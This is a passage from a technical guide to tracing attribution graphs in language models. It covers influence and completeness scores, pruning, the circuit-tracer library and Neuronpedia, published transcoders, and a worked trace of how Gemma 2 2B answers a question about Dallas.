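The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features, since each needs its own backward pass. A ten-token prompt with a thousand active features takes about a thousand passes, which circuit-tracer runs in batches of 256 by default. The table of edges grows faster, roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

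For long prompts, the algorithm can compute the edges into only some of the features. It starts with the edges into the output nodes, estimates which features matter most to the output, and computes the edges into those next. It then updates its estimates and repeats until it has covered a set number of features. It treats a feature as an error until it has computed the edges into that feature. The default limit in circuit-tracer is 7,500 feature nodes. A transcoder with 360 active features per token, like the one Zhuo and colleagues trained, reaches that limit at 21 tokens.

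### Influence along all paths

The algorithm measures each node's importance by computing its influence, which includes its effects along every path to the output. A single edge isn't enough to measure importance because much of a node's effect may pass through other features.

The method replaces each edge weight with its absolute value, then divides it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. The results form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of 0.6 means the source supplies 60% of the target's input, ignoring signs.

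The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. To find the influence of one node on another in exactly two steps, one multiplies the two shares on each two-step path and adds up the results. This is also the rule for multiplying a matrix by itself, as *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing a model's knowledge that prunes attribution graphs in a similar way, sets out. The two-step influences are therefore the entries of A², the three-step influences are those of A³, and so on. The influence matrix B adds them all together:

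B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The shortcut on the right works because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels everything except I. *SCAN* states the formula for matrices whose norm, a measure of size, is below 1, which ensures that an infinite series converges. In a transformer's attribution graph, the series is finite because every edge leads to a later layer or to the output, which limits the number of steps in a path to the number of layers plus one.

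Take a graph with two tokens, E1 and E2, two features, F1 and F2, one error node and one output. F1 gets all of its input from E1. F2 gets 0.6 of its input from F1, 0.2 from E2 and 0.2 from the error node. The output gets 0.7 from F2, 0.1 from F1 and 0.2 from the error node. The influence of each node on the output is then:

| Node | In one step | In two steps | In three steps | Total influence |
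|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.52 |
| E1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Error | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.34 |
| E2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

For example, the path from E1 to the output through F1 and F2 has a strength of 1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the path through F1 alone has a strength of 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. F1's direct edge to the output is weak, but its total influence is 0.42 + 0.10 = 0.52 because it also acts through F2.

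A node's influence is also the chance that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it, if each step is chosen with probability equal to its share. Every walk ends at a token or an error node, because only these have no inputs, so their influences add up to 1 (0.52 + 0.14 + 0.34).

The columns also give the path lengths that Ameisen and colleagues used to compare transcoders. Of the 0.66 that comes from tokens, 0.24 arrives in two steps and 0.42 in three, an average of 2.6 steps. If a graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average the influences, weighting each output by its probability.

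### What absolute values leave out

Influence measures how much a node matters, but not whether its effect is positive or negative. If a feature receives +3 from one source and −2 from another, their shares in the matrix A are 0.6 and 0.4, even though the second source reduces the feature's activation.

The problem gets worse along longer paths. If a feature raises the output by 2 along one path and lowers it by 2 along another, the two effects cancel, but their strengths in B add up. A feature that suppresses a suppressor raises the output, but it looks the same in B as a feature that lowers it. In Anthropic's graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football", and both kinds of edge count as influence.

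Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero before computing the shares. Influence then measures only support, so a feature that only suppresses a competing answer is assigned no influence. With either method, the edges in the finished graph keep their signs, so a researcher can still check whether each step on a path raises or lowers the next node.

### Replacement and completeness scores

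The influence matrix also shows how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the total influence of the tokens on the output:

replacement score = sum of B(output, e) over all tokens e

In the example, the replacement score is 0.52 + 0.14 = 0.66, and the remaining 0.34 comes from the error node. In terms of the random walk, the score is the chance of getting back to the prompt without ending at an error node.

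The completeness score looks at one node at a time. For each node v that has inputs, meaning the features and the output, f(v) is the share of its input that comes from tokens and features instead of errors. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

completeness score = [sum over v of B(output, v) × f(v)] ÷ [sum over v of B(output, v)]

Zhuo and colleagues spell out the definition that Anthropic's comparison uses, and they give the output a weight of 1. In the example, F1 has a share of 1 and a weight of 0.52, F2 has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 0.70, and the output has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 1. The score is (0.52 + 0.56 + 0.80) ÷ 2.22, or about 0.85.

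The two scores differ because an error anywhere on a path costs that whole path its place in the replacement score, while the completeness score still credits the steps that features explain. In fact, the definitions imply an exact relationship:

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) ÷ (average path length)

The average here covers all paths back from the output, including those that end at an error. In the example it is 2.22 steps, and 1 − 0.34 ÷ 2.22 is again 0.85. Path length explains why Anthropic's cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had very different replacement scores on one prompt but similar completeness scores. By this formula, the average path was about 2.0 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 2.9 with the per-layer ones. Errors supplied about a fifth of the input at each step in both graphs, so the longer paths were more likely to end at an error.

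Neither score measures whether the graph is readable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also computes graphs with the model's own neurons as nodes, and the replacement score reaches 1.0 when the graph includes all the neurons. Such a graph leaves no error for error nodes to represent, but it has far too many nodes to follow. A replacement score is therefore informative only alongside the number of active features needed to achieve it.

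### Pruning the graph

Pruning removes nodes first, then edges. The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for about 80% of the total influence. In the example, the five nodes' influences add up to 2.22. F2, F1 and E1 account for 1.74 of that, or 78%. Adding the error node would raise the share to 94%, so the algorithm drops the error node and E2.

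F1 and E1 lie on the same paths, and each gets the full 0.52 for them, so the 80% isn't a share of the output that the graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues say only that the threshold corresponds very roughly to the influence that remains after pruning. To measure the loss, they recompute the scores with the removed nodes counted as errors. In the example, the replacement score falls from 0.66 to 0.52 and the completeness score from 0.85 to 0.78.

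Next, the algorithm scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. It keeps edges in order from highest score to lowest until they account for about 98% of the total score. With the shares from the unpruned example, the edge from F1 to F2 scores 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42, and the edge from F1 to the output scores 0.10.

The next table shows the effect of the node threshold on Anthropic's graph for another acronym prompt:

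| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 removes only 28 more nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, because each remaining node carries more of the influence.

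With the default settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about 10-fold and edges about 500-fold. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and producing a readable graph, and they call the choice arbitrary.

Other papers use different pruning thresholds. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye et al., 2026) keeps 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence, but prunes at 50% for one comparison of French, English and German prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) starts from a node threshold of 0.95, which typically reduces a graph of 600–5,000 features to 200–700. The size of a pruned graph is therefore hard to interpret without knowing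 the thresholds.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses a simpler rule that removes every edge whose absolute value is below a fixed cutoff. Because this rule ignores where an edge leads, it keeps a large edge into a feature that has no effect on the output and may remove a small edge on the main path to the answer.

Researchers usually narrow a pruned graph further by selecting the features that seem important and grouping those with similar roles. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* explains that Neuronpedia's replacement and completeness scores for such a selection credit only the features in it. A low score can therefore mean that the transcoder made large errors, or just that the researcher left many features out. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their own hand-picked diagrams because these often omit necessary but uninteresting features,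 such as those that recognise a prompt as a maths problem.

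## What do Neuronpedia and the circuit-tracer library offer, and for which models?

The circuit-tracer library computes attribution graphs for open-weight models, and the Neuronpedia website runs it for people who don't want to write code. Neither trains transcoders. Hanna and colleagues left that step out because it takes a lot of compute and other libraries already do it. So a researcher can trace a model only if someone has published transcoders for its MLPs or they train their own.

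### The circuit-tracer library

The circuit-tracer library computes a graph, displays it and lets the user test it with interventions, which change a feature's activation in the running model. It needs only one prompt, whereas earlier tools for finding feature circuits required a dataset of prompts and a way of scoring the model's answers. The user names a model and a transcoder set, and the library downloads both from Hugging Face. To intervene, the user specifies a feature's layer, token position and number, and its new activation. The library returns the model's new logits and the new activations of the other features. It can also keep applying the intervention while the model generates a longer text.

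People can use circuit-tracer on Neuronpedia, in a Python notebook or from the command line. The notebook runs on Google Colab's free processors, but these only have enough memory for Gemma 2 2B. A single terminal command computes the graph, prunes it and opens it in the user's browser.

Memory is the main constraint, because a set of transcoders is often much larger than the model. The library keeps the decoder vectors on disk and loads them only when needed, so a model with its transcoders takes up about as much graphics memory as the model alone. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. They tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work had only covered models with up to 2 billion.

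The first version of circuit-tracer worked only with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The library added support for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in August 2025, according to its change log, Decode Research's *Releases*. Since January 2026 it has also supported NNsight, a tool for reading and changing a model's internal activity, which lets it work with almost any language model on Hugging Face. For a new type of model, the user first has to specify where its MLPs and other parts are. NNsight is slower than the default tool, and support for it is still experimental.

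The change log also describes a bug that affects some older graphs. Until version 0.3.1, released on 14 January 2026, the library ignored the direct path of skip transcoders when it calculated errors. This made the error nodes too large in graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 that used skip transcoders, so replacement scores from those graphs are worth recomputing.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, independently wrote a library called Attribute, which also supports CLTs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its own version for internal use. Lindsey and colleagues report that the various implementations reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, although the behaviours studied in small models were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

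### Tracing in the browser

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic. The site began by collecting the public's explanations of individual neurons, then turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains. Lin made the code public in March 2025, two months before the site added circuit tracing.

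To make a graph, a user clicks "New Graph", picks a model and types a prompt. According to Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, the graph appears a few seconds later. It shows the prompt's tokens along the bottom and the model's layers above them. Clicking a node shows the nodes that contribute most to it, the nodes it contributes most to, and details of its feature. The user can also adjust how heavily the site prunes the graph.

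Users can narrow a pruned graph further by pinning nodes to a smaller diagram, called a subgraph. They can also combine features with similar roles into a single node, called a supernode, and name it. In November 2025, Neuronpedia began showing replacement and completeness scores below the subgraph. It also added a "Remix" button for editing a prompt and tracing it again. For Gemma 2 2B, this button also lets users switch between PLTs and a CLT to compare them on the same prompt.

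Users can share a graph or subgraph by copying its URL. They can also download a graph with its labels, or upload one made with other software or for another model. For example, Goodfire uploaded a graph of GPT-2. Neuronpedia also has an API, so a researcher can request a graph with one line of Python. The API limits how many requests each user can make, but Lin raises the limit for free for researchers who ask.

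At first, users could intervene only in code. Neuronpedia added interventions to the browser, under the name "steering", for Gemma 2 2B in August 2025 and for Qwen3-4B by November. The user pins a node, clicks "Steer" and sets the strength. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates this on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "capital" supernode made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the Texas supernode instead made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Users can also steer with features that are not in the graph, such as one for California.

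### Feature pages and automatic labels

Each feature has a page that shows the texts on which it is most active, how often it is active, and which next tokens it makes more likely. Users can also test the feature on their own text. Reading these pages for hundreds of nodes would take a long time, so Neuronpedia has a language model write a short label for each feature.

The site's earlier labelling method looked mainly at the tokens on which a feature was active. It often failed on features whose main role is to predict the next token. In June 2025 Lin introduced a method that gives the labelling model more information:

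- the tokens on which the feature is most active
- the tokens that come immediately after them
- the ten next tokens whose logits the feature raises most
- excerpts of 24 tokens around the points of highest activity

The labelling model looks for a pattern and describes it in as few words as possible. If the pattern is in the tokens that come next, the label begins with "say". For one feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the old method produced "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the label. The new method produced "say 8", because the token after the feature's peak activation was "8" in every example.

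Short labels can leave out a feature's role. The new method labels a feature in layer 21 "cities" because it promotes tokens that are names of cities. Hanna and colleagues put the same feature in a supernode called "capital cities / say a capital city" in their annotated graph of the Dallas prompt. That name fits the feature's position just before the answer much better.

Lin acknowledges that the method may miss subtle patterns that run through longer texts, because it relies heavily on lists of single tokens. The labelling model can also fail to produce a label. For one Gemma 3 27B feature, Neuronpedia displayed a long passage of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's working notes instead. A label is therefore only a first guess, and a researcher whose explanation depends on a feature needs to read the texts that activate it.

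### Models with published transcoders

Most of the available transcoders come from Hanna and Piotrowski, who trained sets for Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and from Google DeepMind, which published sets for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

The Gemma 3 sets are part of Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, and also includes SAEs. To produce it, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Google DeepMind believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

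*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the skip transcoders for attribution graphs. These come in several widths. Those with about 262,000 features per layer allow a richer analysis than those with 16,000, but tracing with them can require a lot of computing resources, especially on the larger models.

*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could trace circuits in Gemma 3, but did not list the model sizes. The site has a button for generating graphs on its page for the instruction-tuned 27B model, but not on the page for the 12B version.

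Two more sets of transcoders followed in April 2026 (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, contributed transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B along with a similar replacement for attention, so graphs made with this set also have attention nodes. The circuit-tracer library added support for the TopK transcoders that researchers at Meta had trained for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

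| Model | Transcoders | Trained by | Where tracing works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PLTs, 16,000 features per layer | Google DeepMind | Browser and code |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT, 2.5 million features | Hanna and Piotrowski | Browser and code |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT, 426,000 features | Hanna and Piotrowski | Code |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PLTs; CLT, 524,000 features | Hanna and Piotrowski | Code |
| Qwen3-4B | PLTs, 164,000 features per layer | Hanna and Piotrowski | Browser and code |
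| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 8B and 14B | PLTs | Hanna and Piotrowski | Code |
| Qwen3-1.7B | PLTs with attention replacement | OpenMOSS | Browser |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | PLTs | Google DeepMind | Code; browser for some, including 27B instruct |
| Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | CLTs | Google DeepMind | Code |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | PLTs with TopK | Meta | Code |
| gpt-oss-20b | CLT | Not stated | Code |

Transcoders usually come out later than the models they are trained on. Neuronpedia hosts SAEs for Google's newer Gemma 4, for example, but lists no transcoders for it. A researcher who trains a set for another model can load it into circuit-tracer with a short configuration file. To display the features, they also have to collect the texts that activate each one most strongly. Since April 2026, they have been able to keep these texts on their own computer instead of uploading them.

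Prompts for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models must also start with the fixed tokens that open a user's turn in a chat. The library sets the errors at the first four positions to zero because the transcoders were not trained on those positions.

### Limits on prompts and graphs

In August 2025, Neuronpedia accepted prompts of up to 64 tokens. The circuit-tracer library has no fixed limit on prompt length, but it caps the number of feature nodes in a graph, so a graph of a long prompt may leave out features that a graph of a shorter one would include. The example settings for Neuronpedia's graph server lower this cap from 7,500 to 5,000, which leaves a 64-token prompt with an average of 78 features per token, or three per layer in Gemma 2 2B.

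Large graphs are also awkward to store and read. The graph file for the prompt "1 2 " is about 2 megabytes, and some files exceed 100 megabytes. For prompts of more than 16 tokens, the site offers a wider view that scrolls sideways, because the nodes would otherwise be too close together to select accurately.

The 64-token limit may have risen since then. In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, open-source software that now runs all of the site's main tools, including circuit tracing. Lin (2026) writes in *Introducing: interp-engine* that its speed lets the site accept longer prompts and host larger models, but gives no new limit for graphs. In one test on DeepSeek V4 Flash, interp-engine was about seven times as fast as the standard Transformers library. That test used the Jacobian lens, a different way of reading a model's internal activity, so it doesn't show how much faster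 circuit tracing has become.

### Use since the launch

Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by 13 June 2025, two weeks after the launch, and over 7,000 by August. These figures exclude graphs that researchers computed on their own machines, and they don't measure how many graphs users analysed.

Neuronpedia last made major additions to its circuit-tracing features in April 2026. Since then, posts on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, have mostly introduced other methods, including a tool for browsing attention heads in June and the Jacobian lens in July.

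## How does a researcher trace a prompt of their own?

In their first case study for circuit-tracer, Hanna and colleagues took the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and examined whether Gemma 2 2B reaches "Austin" by way of Texas, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The order of their steps suits most prompts. A researcher checks what the model predicts, computes the graph, works out what the main features represent, and sorts them into groups. The researcher then uses the groups to form an explanation and tests it by changing features in the running model.

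### Choosing a prompt

An attribution graph starts from candidate next tokens, so the behaviour has to be visible in a single token. The Dallas prompt stops just before the answer, and Gemma 2 2B gives "Austin" a probability of 44%. For a behaviour that takes many words, a researcher can trace one token that represents the whole response. Anthropic trained Claude to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "I" to study why the model refused a request.

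The model also has to get the answer right. If Gemma 2 2B didn't know which state Dallas is in, the graph could only show how it guessed. Small changes in wording can help. Ameisen and colleagues wrote an addition problem as "calc: 36+59=" because their 18-layer model did much better with the prefix.

Tokenisation affects where the prompt should stop. The 18-layer model has a token that works like a caps-lock key, so "NDAG" becomes that token followed by "n" and "dag". The researchers ended the prompt at "(N", which left exactly one token to explain, "dag". For "The International Advanced Security Group", they stopped at "(IA", while Hanna and colleagues' example command for Gemma stops at "(IAS". Neuronpedia lists "Illinois" with and without a leading space as separate Gemma tokens, so a stray space at the end of a prompt can change which token is the right answer.

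The chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, can change the model's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which uses an invented name, with "Pickleball". When Lindsey and colleagues put the question in chat format, the model apologised and wrote that it had no record of such a person. A graph would therefore explain a guess or a refusal, depending on the format. Researchers tracing an instruction-tuned model need to decide which behaviour to study before they choose a format, and they also need suitable transcoders. One circuit-tracer demonstration traces the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with transcoders trained on the base model, which avoids training a new set but may leave larger errors.

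Short prompts are easier to trace because they leave fewer features to interpret. The Dallas prompt has 11 tokens, including a marker at the start of the text. It also helps to avoid prompts that depend mainly on which tokens the attention heads attend to, such as multiple-choice questions, because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed and doesn't explain them.

### The features in the Dallas graph

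The annotated graph that Hanna and colleagues link to has 26 selected nodes. One is the output "Austin", three are the tokens "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and the other 22 are features. The researchers sorted 19 of the features into five groups:

| Group | Active at the token | Number of features | Layers (counted from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | "capital" | 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| State | "state" | 2 | 0, 6 |
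| Texas | "Dallas" | 6 | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| Capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 4 | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
| Preposition followed by place name | "is" | 2 | 18, 19 |

The Texas group is the interesting one because the word "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt. Its features are active at "Dallas", and at "is" their effect combines with that of the features for naming a capital city. So the explanation to test is that "Dallas" activates the Texas features, and Texas and "capital" together produce "Austin".

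The corresponding diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one more step, a group called "say Austin", which both the Texas group and the "say a capital" group feed into. The Gemma graph has no group with that name. It has three ungrouped features instead, all at the last token, in layers 18, 20 and 23.

### Labelling the features

Before forming groups like these, a researcher has to decide what each feature stands for. The evidence comes from the texts on which the feature is active, the next tokens whose scores it raises or lowers, and the features it connects to in the graph.

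Early and late features are usually the easiest to interpret. Many early features respond to a particular word, so the example texts are enough to identify them. On Neuronpedia, two labelling methods that used different language models both gave the label "Texas" to one feature in the first layer of a Gemma 2 2B CLT. Many late features promote a particular word, which shows in their effects on the output. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and take more work. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

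Example texts can be misleading on their own. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that is typically active just before the word "Austin" but lowers that word's score. Someone who read only the example texts would probably label it "say Austin", the opposite of its effect. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate how confident the model is.

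The list of promoted tokens can also mislead. One feature in layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B mainly makes the names of US states less likely, but the tokens it promotes most are fragments of code such as "EDEFAULT", which suggest no role. On Neuronpedia's scale, the feature lowers "Illinois" by 1.35 and "Texas" by 1.20, along with several other states, while it raises "EDEFAULT" by only 0.65.

Even careful readers can misinterpret a feature. Ameisen and colleagues studied one that represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They mistook it for a feature that represents sums ending in 5, because the texts they read continued with such sums. They could check this feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, but a feature for a concept like Texas can't be tested as completely.

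A feature's neighbours can help a researcher choose between two plausible labels, but relying on them too much makes the argument circular. If a researcher calls a feature "Texas" only because it lies between "Dallas" and "Austin", the label is not evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. That evidence has to come from the feature's behaviour on other texts or from an experiment.

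### Forming supernodes

Several features usually represent a single concept, so researchers combine them into a supernode. In the acronym prompt, three features at the word "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

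They grouped features that were active in similar contexts or had similar effects on the output or similar connections, depending on which similarity mattered for the explanation. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a newer attempt that groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

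Grouping features takes judgement because the right group depends on the prompt. One Texas feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to text about law and government in Texas. Only the Texas part matters in the Dallas prompt, so the feature belongs with the other Texas features there, but in a question about state law it might belong elsewhere. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the researchers even included a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

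Grouping features in the Gemma graph involves a similar decision. One layer-20 feature is active at both "Dallas" and "is", but the Texas group includes it only at "Dallas". A researcher who included it at both positions would get a different diagram from the same graph, and would change more of the model's activity when suppressing "Texas".

The software can then draw edges between the groups. For each feature in the receiving group, it adds up the input from the sending group, then averages these sums over the receiving features. The average gives more weight to features that get a larger share of their input from outside their own group, because features that mainly pass a signal around within the group would otherwise dilute the connection to the source.

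This freedom lets a researcher adjust the groups until an experiment works. To guard against that, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

### Contrasting pairs

Before testing the explanation, Hanna and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They found features for California where the first graph had features for Texas. Comparing two such graphs shows which features depend on the city and which belong to the task, and the second graph supplies the California features needed for a swap. The comparison is simplest when both prompts have the same number of tokens, because every position then has a counterpart.

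Pairs can also reveal features that a single graph leaves out. A graph normally includes only active features, but a model may give an answer because something kept a competing feature inactive. Lindsey and colleagues write in their joint report that attribution graphs explain why a model behaved one way, but not why it didn't behave differently. A transcoder has millions of inactive features, so a researcher needs some way to choose which ones to examine.

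Lindsey and colleagues compared prompts about an unknown name and a known one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, a group of "can't answer" features was active. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activated this group, and features for unfamiliar names activated it further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. The researchers then traced those features on the Jordan prompt and found negative edges from features for familiar people and known answers.

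An ordinary graph of the Jordan prompt shows how basketball features make the answer "Basketball" more likely. It does not show that the model tends to refuse by default, or that recognising the name removes the refusal. The Batkin prompt shows which features to look for.

The researchers tested this explanation in both directions. When they strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess, but activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model refuse. Most of the interesting effects required changes large compared with the features' normal activity. The circuit they found is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

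A difference between two graphs can also be accidental, because a concept may activate one set of similar features on one prompt and a different set on another. It is safer to compare groups of similar features than single features, and to repeat the comparison on a second pair of prompts.

### Changing features in the running model

Interventions are simplest with PLTs because each feature writes to only one layer. With a CLT, adding a feature's decoder vector at every layer it writes to can count its effect twice.

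Suppose a layer-1 feature has decoder vectors that add 2 units of some signal to the MLP output in layer 2 and another 2 in layer 3. In the original model, the MLP in layer 3 may produce its 2 units in response to the signal from layer 2. In that case, if a researcher adds 2 units in layer 2 and lets the model run, layer 3 will add the other 2. Adding the feature's decoder vector for layer 3 as well raises the total from 4 units to 6. The excess can become large over many layers.

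Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method called constrained patching:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the feature activations, MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose the features to change, their new activations and a range of layers.
3. Adjust the recorded MLP output of each layer in the range. If a feature's activation goes from 3 to −12, add −15 times its decoder vector for that layer.
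4. Run the model again, holding the MLP outputs in the range at the adjusted values and the attention patterns at the recorded ones. Let the MLPs after the range work as usual.
5. Compare the later features and the output with those from the first run.

In the example, the MLP in layer 3 can't react to the change in layer 2, because its output is already set. The total stays at 4 units.

The layer range determines what the experiment tests. Suppose feature A in layer 5 activates B in layer 7, which activates C in layer 9, which raises the answer's score. If a researcher suppresses A over layers 5 and 6, B will fall almost automatically, because the edge from A to B measures the same direct effect. The experiment mainly tests whether C and the answer's score fall too. If the range extends to layer 9, it can't test this, because the fixed MLP outputs prevent the change in B from reaching C.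 But a range that is too short leaves out decoder vectors through which A acts.

Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several end layers for each group and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer. This helps find a layer where the group matters, but it also makes the effect look as strong as possible. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence, partly because they don't follow automatically from the method.

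The alternative is iterative patching, in which the software recalculates the features within the range after each change. A change in layer 1 can then alter features in layer 2, which can alter others in layer 3. At the end of the range, the software puts the resulting residual stream back into the model. This includes indirect effects that constrained patching leaves out, but errors can build up as the software repeatedly encodes and decodes the features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking the edges of a graph. Circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default, so a researcher who wants constrained patching has to select it.

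### Why researchers use negative values

Switching a feature off by setting it to zero often changes the output very little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The model may represent Texas partly through features outside the chosen group, or through activity that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Constrained patching also leaves out whatever the features write to layers beyond the patched range.

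Suppose the Texas group supplies 60% of the model's Texas signal. Setting the group to zero leaves the other 40%, which may be enough to produce "Austin". Multiplying the group's activations by −1 instead gives −60% + 40% = −20%, so the signal points slightly away from Texas.

The strength needed varies between groups. In the acronym example, multiplying the group for "say a word with A in second place" by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, while multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. That group contained only one feature, compared with six in the "say D" group, and the feature's effect on the answer was mostly indirect.

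Transcoder features are never negative in normal operation, so a strong negative value puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce. An effect that appears at −1 is therefore better evidence than one that appears only at −10. A researcher who tries several strengths should report all of them.

### Testing the path through Texas

For the Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the changed features to have an effect. They multiplied the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The five most likely next tokens changed as follows:

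| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

"Austin" lost about four-fifths of its probability, and "Sacramento", the capital of the new state, became the top prediction. The result supports the idea that Gemma 2 2B represents the state as a separate step. But features at ten times their normal strength might raise "Sacramento" directly, by a route that the model doesn't use for the original question. The experiment also made two changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

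Lin avoided both problems by switching off one group at a time in the browser. Without the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. Without the capital group, its answer still reflected the state but no longer the request for a capital. Lin calls this strong evidence for the explanation, but not proof.

On Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues also measured how each change affected the other groups. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". These measurements reveal more than the final answer alone, because they show two separate paths that meet just before the output. The researchers also swapped in places other than US states, but these swaps required larger activations.

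The Haiku graph has direct positive edges from Dallas features to "Austin" as well as the path through Texas, so the model seems to combine the two-step route with a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

Some effects appear only in a longer continuation. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Gemma 2 2B normally continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the features for Spanish by −2 at every position except the opening marker, the model still wrote about basketball but switched to English, continuing with "basket for the Boston Celtics". A test on the next token alone could have missed the switch, since "basket" doesn't show which language will follow.

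### What to record

Another researcher can repeat a trace only with a fairly detailed record:

- the exact prompt, including spaces and any chat template, and the tokens it produces
- the exact model, including whether it is the base or the instruction-tuned version, and the number format in which the software loaded it
- the name of the transcoder set and the version of the tracing software
- the output tokens traced, the limit on feature nodes and the pruning thresholds
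- the layer, token position and number of every feature used, with its label and group
- for each intervention, the features' original and new activations, the layer range, the patching method and whether attention patterns stayed fixed
- the output probabilities before and after, along with the attempts that failed

The circuit-tracer library can save the complete graph, and a Neuronpedia link stores the selected features, their groups and the pruning threshold. The link to the Dallas graph doesn't contain the intervention settings, so a researcher has to record them separately.

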